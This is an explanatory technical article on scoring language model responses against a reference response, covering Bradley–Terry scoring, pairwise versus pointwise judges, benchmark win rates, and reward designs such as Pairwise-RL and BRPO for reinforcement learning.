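# Scoring a language model's response by comparing it with a reference response

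## What does it mean to score a response against a reference?

Scoring against a reference measures how good a language model's answer is by comparing it with another answer to the same request, the reference. A second model, called the judge, reads both and either decides which is better or estimates the probability that the new one is better. Developers use these verdicts to rank and train models. The method is useful for writing such as cover letters and explanations. Most readers would agree that some versions are better than others, but a program has no correct answer to check them against, as it would for a maths problem.

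A prompt is the text a user sends to a model, and a response is the text the model returns. The same prompt can produce many responses, because the model usually draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution. Researchers therefore treat a model in training as a distribution over responses to a prompt and call it the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

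Suppose the prompt is "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" Response A reads, "Cold makes the starch recrystallise faster, which firms the crumb. Keep bread at room temperature, or freeze it." Response B reads, "The fridge dries bread out, so it goes hard." Most people who know the subject would pick A, since B leaves out the main cause. One item of preference data records the prompt, both responses and which response the person preferred.

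Developers can use preference data to train two kinds of automatic grader. A pointwise scorer takes the prompt and one response and returns one number, so it grades response A without access to response B. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual way to build one, which is to add a small linear layer to a language model. The layer converts the model's internal state at the last token into a score.

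A pairwise judge reads the prompt and both responses together. It often needs no special training, because a developer can instruct an existing language model to compare the two and reply with a letter for the winner or for a tie. Other judges return a probability or a pair of scores. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation toolkit whose default judge gives each response a mark from 0 to 10. The software then converts the gap between the marks into a probability, so that 8 against 5 becomes about 0.71. Unlike a pointwise score, each mark may depend on what the other response contains.

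### The Bradley–Terry model and the per-prompt offset

A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links single scores to pairwise choices. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the probability of preferring A to B is

P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If a scorer gives A 3.1 and B 2.4, the difference is 0.7, and the predicted probability that A is preferred is σ(0.7), or about 0.67. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1−p)), which is about 0.7 when p is 0.67. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of a preference therefore equal the difference between the two scores.

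A developer fits a scorer by adjusting its parameters until its predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The loss on each record is the negative logarithm of the probability the scorer gave to the response the person chose. If response A scores 3.1 and response B scores 2.4, the loss is 0.40 if the person chose A and 1.10 if they chose B. The scorer changes more if they chose B.

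Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. If we add 10 to both scores, A has 13.1 and B has 12.4, but the difference is still 0.7, so the preference is still 0.67 and the loss is unchanged. No amount of preference data can therefore show which pair of scores is right. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the general result that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by a quantity that depends on the prompt. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) concludes that the data do not determine the scores without a further constraint. One common constraint, which Rafailov and colleagues mention, is to make the scores average zero on every prompt.

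The per-prompt offset is the constant that one can add to a prompt's scores without consequence. It can differ from prompt to prompt, which makes raw scores from different prompts hard to compare. A scorer could give 13.1 to a good answer about bread and 2.0 to an equally good answer about chess, and its training would not penalize the difference.

Comparing A with a reference response, B, avoids this problem. If A scores 3.1 and B scores 2.4, the difference is 0.7. It is still 0.7 if the scores are 13.1 and 12.4, because the offset cancels when we subtract. The logistic function converts the difference into a win probability, the probability that A is better than B.

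### Three things that papers call a reference

The word "reference" has at least three meanings in this literature, and they often turn up in the same paper.

A judge compares the new response with a reference response, which answers the same prompt and which a person or a model may have written. The reference doesn't need to be good, or even correct, because the judge only has to decide whether the new response is better. Papers also call the reference the anchor or the baseline.

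A reference can be an answer key, a correct solution that a program uses to check the new response. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, describe the usual arrangement for maths and code, in which a checker uses a known solution or a set of software tests to pass or fail the response. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the simplest such rule, a reward of 1 if the output is equivalent to the stored answer and 0 otherwise. A response that matches the key therefore gets full marks, rather than the tie (a win probability of 0.5) it would get for matching a reference response it was supposed to beat.

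The reference policy is a model, whereas the reference response is a text. The model is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. Training penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows when the policy gives high probability to responses that the reference policy would rarely produce. In the standard objective, as Rafailov and colleagues write it, training maximises the expected reward minus this divergence times a constant β. The penalty compares probabilities and doesn't involve a judge. The reference policy may also have written the reference response, but it doesn't have to.

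Papers use these terms inconsistently. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, train a policy to beat an anchor response. They call the anchor the "ground truth", which suggests an answer key, and their objective also contains a reference policy. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, count the AlpacaEval benchmark among "reference-free" methods, meaning that it has no answer key, although it compares every response with one from a baseline model. From here on, "reference response" means the response to beat.

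### Benchmarks that compare every model with one baseline

The most visible use of reference responses is in public rankings of chat models. Comparing every model with every other quickly becomes impractical as models are added, because M models form M(M−1)/2 pairs. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, compared every pair of 22 models on 750 prompts, which took 173,250 comparisons for each judge. By their count, comparing all the models with a single model, called the anchor, takes 16,500. Benchmark designers usually use an anchor, which answers every prompt once to provide the reference responses for all the other models.

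AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, which its designers chose to represent what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. According to Dubois and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo writes the reference responses, and a judge that also runs on GPT-4 Turbo compares each of them with the response of the model under evaluation. The two responses appear in random order. The judge's output is a probability. Lushtaku and colleagues explain that the judge replies with a single token naming one of the responses, and the software uses the token probabilities instead of the choice itself.

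The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities over all 805 prompts, expressed as a percentage. This can differ from the percentage of comparisons the model wins. A model with win probabilities of 0.9 on one prompt and 0.4 on another has an average of 65 per cent, although it won only one of the two comparisons. Papers use "win rate" for both quantities. Dubois and colleagues note that the AlpacaEval figure is easy to interpret because the baseline scores exactly 50 per cent against itself, and a win rate of 65 per cent becomes 35 per cent if the two models exchange roles.

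Arena-Hard uses harder prompts and a more elaborate judgement. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, began with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the responses of two anonymous models. They grouped the prompts into about 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo rate each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for technical accuracy. They then drew 500 prompts from the topics with high ratings.

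The reference responses in Arena-Hard come from GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. The judge first writes its own solution to the prompt, then gives one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. It judges each prompt twice, with the order of the responses swapped, for a total of 1,000 judgements per model. Li and colleagues fit a Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons and rank the models by their win rates against GPT-4-0314. They report a cost of about 20 dollars per model.

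A later version, which Lushtaku and colleagues list as Arena-Hard v2.0, has 750 prompts and uses two baselines instead of one. OpenAI's o3-mini provides the reference responses for the hard prompts, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash provides them for creative writing. Win rates from the two versions cannot be compared because they are measured against different reference responses.

### Training in which beating the reference is the reward

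The other use is in reinforcement learning, which runs in a loop. The policy writes a response to a prompt, a grader assigns it a reward, and an algorithm updates the policy's parameters to make high-reward responses more probable and low-reward responses less probable. When the grader was trained on human preference data, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The grader is traditionally a pointwise scorer. Xu and colleagues replace it with a judge that reads the new response together with the anchor, and they use the probability that the new response wins as the reward.

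Papers on this subject mostly use two algorithms. Both are based on the fact that a reward means little on its own, since a reward of 0.7 may be excellent on a hard prompt and ordinary on an easy one.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) deals with this by training another network, the value function, to predict the reward from the prompt and the part of the response written so far. The advantage is the actual reward minus this prediction. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. It also limits the size of each step. Once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one leaves a narrow band around 1 in the direction the advantage favours, that token stops affecting the update.

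Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, removes the value function, typically a network about as large as the policy. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, and the grader assigns a reward to each. To calculate a response's advantage, GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from the response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the advantages are roughly 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on the size of a step and usually adds a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference policy.

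Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences. Rewards of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48 produce the same four advantages as the more widely spread rewards above, even though these responses are nearly tied. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that keeps the subtraction but drops the division, because dividing gives extra weight to prompts whose rewards hardly vary.

Subtracting the group mean already cancels the per-prompt offset, which limits what a reference can add. Suppose a pointwise scorer supplies the rewards, and a developer subtracts the reference response's score from all 64 of them. The mean falls by the same amount, so the advantages do not change. A reference response can affect GRPO only in some other way, such as through the curve of the logistic function or a judge that reads both texts.

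### What changes when the judge reads both texts

When responses are scored separately, the reference response contributes one number per prompt. Subtracting that number shifts the scores of all new responses to the prompt equally, so their order stays the same. With a judge that reads both texts at once, the order may depend on the reference. The verdict may also change when the two responses swap positions. A may beat the reference and the reference may beat B without A beating B, which separate scores would rule out. A long, heavily formatted or very strong reference may favour some kinds of new response over others. A win probability of 0.7 on the bread question may not reflect the same margin of quality as 0.7 on a request for a cover letter. These complications are worth accepting only if comparing two responses side by side reveals something that grading each one alone would miss.

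## What can a judge that reads both responses express that two separate scores cannot?

A pairwise judge has two possible advantages over a pointwise scorer. Its verdicts on several pairs can form patterns that no set of scores could produce, and it can use each response to check the other. On a test with one pair per prompt, only the checking can help, because two scores can express any verdict on two responses.

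### What separate scores force

Let p(x, y, y') be a pairwise judge's probability that response y to prompt x is better than response y'. The judge can return any value between 0 and 1 for any pair of texts, and its verdict on one pair places no limit on the others. With pointwise scores r(x, y), the Bradley–Terry model requires the form

p(x, y, y') = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')).

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) describes an unrestricted function of both responses as strictly more general than two separate scores, because it doesn't assume each response has a score of its own.

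When the probability p that A beats B is σ(A's score − B's score), swapping the two responses always changes p to 1 − p. For example, if the difference is about 0.85, p is 0.7, and swapping the responses changes the difference to −0.85 and the probability to 0.3. A pairwise judge can break this rule by favouring whichever response comes first, so developers often average its verdicts over both orders.

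Separate scores also force log-odds to add along a chain. Write L(A, B) for the log-odds that A is better than B. Under Bradley–Terry this equals r(A) − r(B), so

L(A, C) = L(A, B) + L(B, C),

because r(B) cancels. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.7, and B beats C with probability 0.7. The log-odds of 0.7 are 0.847. Two such steps make about 1.695, and σ(1.695) is 0.845. No scorer can produce the first two probabilities together with any other value for A over C.

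A pairwise judge can give A 0.6 against C, and this may be reasonable. Perhaps A is more accurate and slightly longer than B, and B is more accurate and slightly longer than C. The judge may ignore these small differences in length but penalize A for being much longer than C. If the penalty were large enough, the judge would prefer C to A, and its three verdicts would form a cycle.

Conversely, if log-odds add along every chain, we can construct separate scores by picking any response as a reference, giving it a score of 0, and giving every other response its log-odds against the reference. Separate scores can therefore reproduce a pairwise judge if and only if the judge's log-odds add along every chain.

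*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) identifies a case in which preference data always meet this condition. For each prompt, the winning response is drawn from one source and the losing response is drawn independently from another. The preferences then fit Bradley–Terry exactly, and a response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the winning source to its probability under the losing source. A developer can create such data by having a good generator write all the winners and a bad one write all the losers. A pairwise judge trained on these data has no pattern to learn beyond what separate scores can express.

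When the data violate additivity, training still produces scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training finds the scores whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with more weight on pairs that occur more often in the data. If the three pairs in the example, with preferences 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, are equally common, the best-fitting scores for A, B and C are about 0.42, 0 and −0.42. These scores predict 0.60 for both A over B and B over C, and 0.70 for A over C. The ranking is right, but each probability is off by about 0.1.

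### What reading both responses adds and what it costs

Suppose two solutions to a maths problem are each twenty lines long and differ only in line 12, where one says 7 × 8 = 56 and the other says 7 × 8 = 54. A pairwise judge can compare the texts to find that line, then check one multiplication. A pointwise scorer has to check every line of each solution. If it misses the error, the two solutions will probably get the same score.

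Separate scores could express the right verdict here, since the correct solution only has to score higher. Reading both responses makes that verdict easier to reach because the judge can learn from one while assessing the other, though what it reads can also mislead it.

The main drawback of a pairwise judge is that it doesn't score each response independently. A developer can store a pointwise score and compare it later with the score of any other response to the same prompt, but a pairwise verdict applies only to the two responses compared. Scoring 64 responses takes 64 calls to a pointwise scorer, while comparing every pair takes 2,016 calls to a pairwise judge, or 4,032 if the judge reads each pair in both orders. Adding a 65th response takes one more pointwise call or at least 64 more pairwise calls.

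*Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie and Fathullah, 2024) reduces the number of comparisons needed to rank a set of candidate responses. It treats each comparison as evidence about the difference between two scores, and infers the full ranking from a sample of pairs. With many candidates, as few as 2 per cent of the comparisons performed about as well as all of them. The method can use fewer comparisons because it assumes that the responses have scores, which a pairwise judge doesn't need to assume.

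Comparing each of the 64 responses with one reference response takes only 64 calls, but if log-odds don't add, using a different reference may change their ranking.

### Storing a vector instead of a score

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, found a way to drop additivity and still read each response only once. Their model turns each response into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and computes preferences from pairs of vectors. In the smallest version each response has two numbers, a and b, and the log-odds of A over B are

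L(A, B) = a(A) × b(B) − b(A) × a(B).

If b is 1 for every response, L is a(A) − a(B), which is Bradley–Terry again. Letting b vary removes the additivity condition. The vectors (0.85, 0.24) for A, (0, 1) for B and (−0.85, 0.24) for C give probabilities of 0.7 for A over B, 0.7 for B over C and 0.6 for A over C, the pattern that separate scores could not produce. Swapping two responses reverses the sign of L, so p still becomes 1 − p. Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough vectors can represent any set of log-odds that change sign when the responses are swapped.

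In experiments, the vector model was almost perfectly accurate on preferences that form cycles, where a Bradley–Terry scorer did no better than chance. It also consistently beat the Bradley–Terry scorer on RewardBench, a standard test of about 3,000 response pairs covering chat, reasoning and safety. But the model computes A's vector without reading B, so it can't use one solution to find the error in the other.

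### The forms a verdict can take

Early pairwise judges were existing language models with a new output added. PairRM, from *LLM-Blender* (2023), joins the prompt and both responses into one sequence and returns a score for each response. The difference between the two scores measures the model's confidence that one response is better. Each score applies only to that pair, so when response A is compared with C instead of B, the model computes a new score for A.

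A judge can also answer in words. Xu and colleagues train their judge to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether one response is better than the other, and they use the probability of "yes". A language model computes a number called a logit for every possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities. If tokens other than "yes" and "no" have almost no probability, the log-odds of "yes" approximately equal its logit minus the logit of "no". The judge computes both logits after reading both responses, so neither logit is a score for one response, as it would be in a Bradley–Terry model. The log-odds that A is better than B and that B is better than C therefore need not add up to the log-odds that A is better than C.

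Other judges write out their reasoning before naming the better response. Mahan and colleagues sample 32 judgements from such a judge and take the majority verdict, because the reasoning can differ between runs. Voting raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the general-instruction dataset they had trained the judge on, and by 3.8 points on RewardBench. The share of votes for a response can also serve as its win probability. A developer could instead ask for two marks at the end of the explanation, like those JudgeArena's default judge gives.

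The judge can also state a probability directly. Landesberg (2026) compared stated probabilities with token probabilities in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, using OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge. The stated probabilities differed from the actual frequency of correct verdicts by 0.12 on average, and the token probabilities by 0.27. How the probability is obtained can therefore matter a good deal when it is used as the reward.

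A judge's written explanation may be wrong even when its verdict is right. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges' critiques with human critiques of the same responses. They report that 20 to 30 per cent of correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, and that 44 per cent did for one 7-billion-parameter judge. In one example, about the causes of the French Revolution, the judge chose the better response but called both factually correct, although the human critic had found errors in the worse one. A judge with only two possible verdicts can often guess correctly, and rewarding only correct verdicts reinforces those guesses. Wang and colleagues therefore also reward critiques that resemble the human ones.

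### Are pairwise judges more accurate?

Xu and colleagues trained a pairwise judge and a traditional pointwise scorer on 261,760 comparisons labelled by people. They then measured how often each agreed with the labelled preference on three test sets: in-house Chinese data similar to the training data, a set with unfamiliar prompts, and RewardBench.

| Test set | Pairwise, one order | Pairwise, other order | Pairwise, both orders combined | Pointwise |
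|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training data | 0.683 | 0.684 | 0.695 | 0.658 |
| Unfamiliar prompts | 0.744 | 0.705 | 0.744 | 0.709 |
| RewardBench | 0.895 | 0.902 | 0.910 | comparable |

The pairwise judge beat the pointwise scorer by 3.7 points on familiar data and 3.5 on unfamiliar prompts. Some of this lead came from reading every pair twice, once in each order. With a single reading, the judge was only about 2.5 points ahead on familiar data, and on unfamiliar prompts it was slightly worse than the scorer in one of the two orders. The paper gives no error bars. The graders also differ in their output, since the judge answers with a word, as language models normally do, while the scorer has to learn to produce a number.

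An experiment by Mahan and colleagues helps to separate the effect of reading both responses together from the effect of how the judge gives its answer. They trained three graders from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback: a Bradley–Terry scorer, a PairRM-style judge with an added output, and a judge that answers with a word. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, all three were right about 73 to 74 per cent of the time. On RewardBench, the judge that answers with a word beat the other two, with 78.9 per cent. The PairRM-style judge also reads both responses, so joint reading alone can't explain the better result. A version trained to reason before answering reached 81.9 per cent.

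Landesberg found a larger advantage in a different task, best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n responses and a judge picks one. GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of responses in two ways. It scored each response alone from 0 to 100, and it also read both responses together and chose A, B or a tie. Landesberg measured recovery, which is 0 per cent if the judge chooses no better than chance and 100 per cent if it always picks the response that the dataset labels as higher quality.

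Separate scores tied on 59.8 per cent of the pairs, while direct comparison tied on 3.9 per cent. Recovery rose from 21.1 per cent with separate scores to 61.2 per cent with direct comparison. Both recovery figures were raised by 500 easy pairs in which one response was deliberately unhelpful.

Ties were common because GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on the 100-point scale. It gave both responses the same score in 3,662 pairs whose quality labels differed. When it read the two responses in each of these pairs together, it chose one of them 97.9 per cent of the time and was right in 78.5 per cent of cases. GPT-5 could evidently tell many of the responses apart, but its scores were too coarse to reflect this.

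Another of Landesberg's tests gives limited support to the idea that finer scores might do as well as comparison. On 500 prompts with several responses each, averaging five separate scores per response cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99 to 29 per cent, but raised accuracy only from 48.4 to 51.4 per cent.

The advantage also disappeared in a stricter test with four responses per prompt, where the judge either scored each response once or compared all six pairs. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, on 100 prompts, recovery was 26.2 per cent for scoring and 12.3 per cent for comparison. With GPT-5, on 40 prompts, it was 79.8 per cent for scoring and 68.6 per cent for comparison. Comparison also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and GPT-5's scores recovered far less, 21 per cent, in Landesberg's main test of 5,000 prompts. Even so, the results show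 that a judge comparing responses can avoid ties and still make worse choices than one scoring them separately.

### A pointwise scorer that learns from comparisons

*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against the need for joint reading. Its model reads one response, writes a critique and ends with a score from 0 to 10. It learns from pairs in which people have marked the better response. For each pair, the model writes several critiques of each response (four in the main experiments). A critique of the preferred response gets a reward of 1 if its score exceeds the rejected response's average score by a set margin, and −1 otherwise. Critiques of the rejected response are rewarded for giving a low enough score. GRPO then makes the successful critiques more likely.

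The comparison happens only during training. Afterwards the model scores each response alone, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of responses.

Song and colleagues trained several graders from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 21,000 pairs. They tested the graders on RM-Bench, which checks whether a grader notices small changes in content and ignores style, and JudgeBench, which has 350 difficult pairs on subjects such as maths and coding. The pairwise judge averaged 77.7 per cent and IRPM 77.1. The pairwise judge was better on RM-Bench, by 84.3 to 79.6, and IRPM was better on JudgeBench, by 74.6 to 71.1.

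A conventional Bradley–Terry scorer trained from the same starting model on the same data averaged 71.6, which was 5.5 points below IRPM. Both methods are pointwise, but the Bradley–Terry scorer writes no critique. IRPM and the pairwise judge differed by only 0.6 points, so much of the advantage that people attribute to pairwise judges may come from reasoning before the verdict. In a separate test with an 8-billion-parameter model, removing the critique from IRPM lowered its score by 2.4 points.

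The pairwise judge kept a small lead when both methods could write the same number of critiques in training. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it was ahead by 1.9, 0.9 and 1.4 points at three budgets. Song and colleagues therefore say that IRPM approaches the accuracy of pairwise judges.

IRPM needed much less computation when used to train other models. With eight responses per prompt, it made eight evaluations, while RRM, a pairwise judge that compared each response with four others, made 32. Grading took 210 seconds per training step with IRPM and 560 with RM-R1, another pairwise judge. IRPM took 22 hours longer to train than RM-R1 but saved 61 hours in the reinforcement learning that followed.

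### What happens when separate scores imitate a pairwise judge

Xu and colleagues tried to turn a finished pairwise judge into separate scores that PPO's value function could learn from. The value function has to predict the reward, but a reward that comes from a comparison depends partly on a reference response that the policy never sees. One solution is to show the value function the reference. The alternative they tried was distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. They trained a pointwise scorer, which read the new response and the reference separately, to bring the difference between its two scores closer to the judge's win probability. The value function then learned from the scorer without reading the reference.

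The resulting policy scored 2.3 to 3.1 points lower on five of the six abilities they tested. Reasoning fell from 39.5 to 36.8 and coding from 18.9 to 15.8, while instruction following rose from 38.0 to 38.4. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to information lost in distillation, since the scorer has to rate each text without seeing the other, while the judge can compare them directly. However, they don't report the scorer's accuracy, and the more successful value function had the advantage of reading the reference.

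Additivity can't explain the loss, because each prompt had only one reference response. Separate scores can then reproduce any set of verdicts if the reference gets 0 and each new response gets the number the judge returned for it. Suitable scores therefore exist, but the scorer has to produce each one from one response alone.

The training target made this harder. A new response exactly as good as the reference has a win probability of 0.5, so the paper's formula requires a gap of 0.5 between the scores of two equally good texts. Log-odds are 0 for a tie, so using them as the target would fix that, but the scorer would still have to find the slip in line 12 without a second solution to compare against.

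## How does a comparison with a reference become a training reward?

Reinforcement learning needs one number for each response the policy writes. A pairwise judge can supply it, but the developer must first choose a reference response and decide how to turn the verdict into a number. Two algorithms from 2025 differ on both choices. Pairwise-RL, which Xu and colleagues developed at ByteDance, stores one reference response for each prompt and uses the win probability as the reward. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Alibaba, introduces Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), which picks a new reference from the policy's own responses during training and reduces the verdict to +1 or −1.

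### Pairwise-RL: a stored reference and a win probability

Before training, the starting model writes several responses to each prompt, and a pointwise scorer picks the best one as the reference. During training, the policy writes its own responses. Suppose the prompt is the bread question, the stored reference is response B, and the policy writes response A.

The judge compares the policy's response, A, with the reference, B, twice. When the question is whether A is better than B, it gives "yes" a probability of, say, 0.72. When the question is whether B is better than A, it gives "no" a probability of 0.64. The reward is the average, 0.68. If A were an exact copy of B, the two questions would be identical, so the probabilities of "yes" and "no" would add up to 1 and the reward would be 0.5, whatever the judge's position bias.

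Training maximises the average over prompts and responses of

p(x, y, y\*) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy),

where x is the prompt, y the new response and y\* the stored reference. The reference policy is the starting model, so in Pairwise-RL the same model wrote the reference responses. Xu and colleagues set β to 0.001. A divergence of 100, summed over the tokens of a response, would therefore cost 0.1, as much as a fall in win probability from 0.68 to 0.58. They kept the penalty this small because the policy could move a long way from the starting model without reward hacking.

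PPO then has to divide the credit among the tokens, although the judge's reward arrives only after the last one. This is the job of the value function. After each token, it predicts the final reward. If its prediction rises from 0.50 to 0.58 as response A mentions starch, those tokens probably helped. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the advantage of token t is

A_t = δ_t + λδ_(t+1) + λ²δ_(t+2) + …,

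where each δ is the change in the prediction caused by one token. For the last token, δ is the actual reward minus the last prediction.

The constant λ, which Xu and colleagues set to 0.95, determines how quickly later changes lose influence. For a token 100 places before the end, the actual reward has a weight of about 0.95^100, or 0.006. Nearly all of that token's advantage comes from the value function's predictions, so an inaccurate value function can make the advantage wrong even when the judge's verdict is right.

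### Predicting a reward that depends on an unseen text

Rewards in Pairwise-RL are unusually hard for the value function to predict because they depend on the reference as well as the response. A half-written answer about bread might end up with a reward of 0.8 when compared with response B, but 0.4 when compared with a reference that also explains how to revive a stale loaf. The policy's input contains only the prompt and the text generated so far, so a value function with the same input can't predict which of these rewards the answer will get.

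One remedy is to give the value function the stored reference as well. Xu and colleagues worry that this creates a new mismatch, because the value function would have the reference but the policy would choose its next token without it. The best continuation given the reference may be one that the policy would almost never write.

This worry seems overstated. The value function learns from responses the policy wrote without access to the reference. It can therefore learn the reward such responses usually get against a particular reference, which is what PPO needs it to predict.

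The other remedy was the pointwise scorer from the previous section, which imitated the judge and let the value function learn without access to the reference. The policy's advantages still used the judge's win probability, so any disagreement between the scorer and the judge added error to the advantages.

They compared the two remedies on a small in-house model:

| Ability | Value function reads the reference | Value function learns from the scorer |
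|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 39.5 | 36.8 |
| Maths | 36.4 | 34.0 |
| Coding | 18.9 | 15.8 |
| Knowledge | 58.6 | 55.7 |
| Language | 59.5 | 57.2 |
| Instruction following | 38.0 | 38.4 |

Xu and colleagues chose the version that reads the reference for their main 70-billion-parameter experiment. But the two versions differ in both the input and the training target. Testing a value function that reads only the prompt and the response, but learns directly from the judge's rewards, would show which difference matters. If it did nearly as well as the version that reads the reference, the other version's weaker results would be due to the imitation scorer rather than the missing reference.

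### BRPO: a reference from the policy's own responses

GRPO avoids this difficulty because it has no value function. If every response in a group is compared with the same reference, the group's mean reward reflects how hard that reference is to beat. BRPO is a variant of GRPO for creative writing that needs no stored references.

For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses. The algorithm picks one at random as the reference, and a 32-billion-parameter judge compares each of the others with it. In each comparison, the judge first writes criteria that suit the prompt, then a critique, and finally a score from 0 to 10 for each of the two responses. A response gets +1 if its score is higher than the reference's and −1 otherwise. If the judge repeats the comparison, the response must win every time to get +1.

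BRPO uses these numbers directly as the advantages, without subtracting the group's mean or dividing by its standard deviation. Every token therefore has an advantage of +1 in a winning response and −1 in a losing one.

If the reference is very good or very bad, almost every response gets the same reward. BRPO therefore drops a prompt from the batch if the average reward of its group is above 0.6 or below −0.6. In a group of 16, it keeps the prompt if 4 to 12 responses beat the reference.

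Jia and colleagues first considered using a good response from an earlier round as the reference, but rejected this because the policy improves during training, so the old response would soon be weak by comparison. A reference from the current group is always about as good as the policy's current responses.

A drawback of BRPO is that its reward doesn't show whether the policy is improving. The reference improves along with the policy, so about half the responses should win at any stage of training. Jia and colleagues had to train a separate pointwise scorer to track the policy's improvement. In Pairwise-RL, the references are stored, so the average win probability rises as the policy improves relative to them.

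### Does the advantage average zero?

Jia and colleagues justify leaving out the subtraction by saying that BRPO's advantages already have an expected value of zero. The reference and the other responses come from the same policy, so when the reference is compared with another response, either is equally likely to be better. If the judge has no position bias and always picks a winner, +1 and −1 are equally likely.

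But the judge doesn't always pick a winner. Two responses can get the same mark, and two votes can disagree. BRPO counts both cases as −1. If a share u of the comparisons has no clear winner, a response wins with probability (1 − u)/2 and gets −1 with probability (1 + u)/2. The average is

(1 − u)/2 − (1 + u)/2 = −u.

If 10 per cent of comparisons have no clear winner, the average advantage is −0.1. The formula also applies to the reference, which cannot beat itself and so should get −1. In a group of 16 with no other ties, this −1 alone lowers the average to −1/16.

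The filter can correct some of this. If the judge ranks all 16 responses consistently and without ties, the number of winners is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 15. The filter keeps the nine cases from 4 to 12, and the average over these is exactly zero. It discards the other seven cases, which make up 44 per cent of prompts.

The correction is less effective when the responses are hard to tell apart. If each of two votes is equally likely to go either way, a response wins both a quarter of the time. The average advantage is about −0.53 before filtering and still about −0.37 afterwards.

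A negative average advantage does limited harm. The probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1, so training can't lower them all at once. Adding the same constant to every advantage therefore doesn't change the expected update, although it does make individual updates noisier.

Treating ties as losses does more than shift every reward by a constant, because a response that matches an excellent reference gets the same −1 as one that loses badly. Jia and colleagues leave open whether a split vote should earn 0 instead.

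The average reward can be far from zero in any one group, even when it is zero over many groups. If the reference happens to be weak and 12 of 16 responses win, the group's average is +0.5, and BRPO makes some mediocre responses more probable. GRPO would subtract the 0.5, giving each winner +0.5 and each loser −1.5 before dividing by the standard deviation.

Wrong verdicts add more noise. On in-house pairs of creative writing, the judge agreed with the recorded preference only 57.5 per cent of the time, or 59.2 per cent with a majority of eight votes. At 57.5 per cent, the better of two responses would get an average reward of just 0.15 when compared with the worse one, although each reward is +1 or −1. Many comparisons have to be averaged for such a small difference to show up in training.

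### Other reward designs

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same reward to train a storytelling model. The algorithm picks a random response from each group as the pivot and gives it a reward of 0. Each other response gets +1 if the judge prefers it to the pivot and −1 if not. Since this judge always picks a winner, the expected average reward is zero if the judge has no position bias.

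*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares each response with an opponent drawn at random from the other five in its group of six. A win gets a reward of +2 and a loss gets −2. One unusual reference can't distort the whole group's rewards, but each reward depends more on luck. The second-best response gets −2 if it draws the best, while the fifth-best gets +2 if it draws the worst. With a single shared reference and a consistent judge, a worse response can never get a higher reward than a better one.

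Wei and colleagues also subtract 5 points if the policy writes an outline for a short text or omits one for a long text, and up to 5 points for a bad length. A win scores only 4 points more than a loss, so a response that wins with the wrong structure scores lower than one that loses with the right structure.

The Chinese company MiniMax used stored references to train its M1 reasoning model on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. Several models wrote candidate references, and MiniMax chose the most suitable one with a Swiss-round scoring system. This system pairs candidates with similar results in each round, so it can rank them without comparing every pair. M1's response then received a reward of 1 if it was better than the reference, 0 if it was similar and −1 if it was worse.

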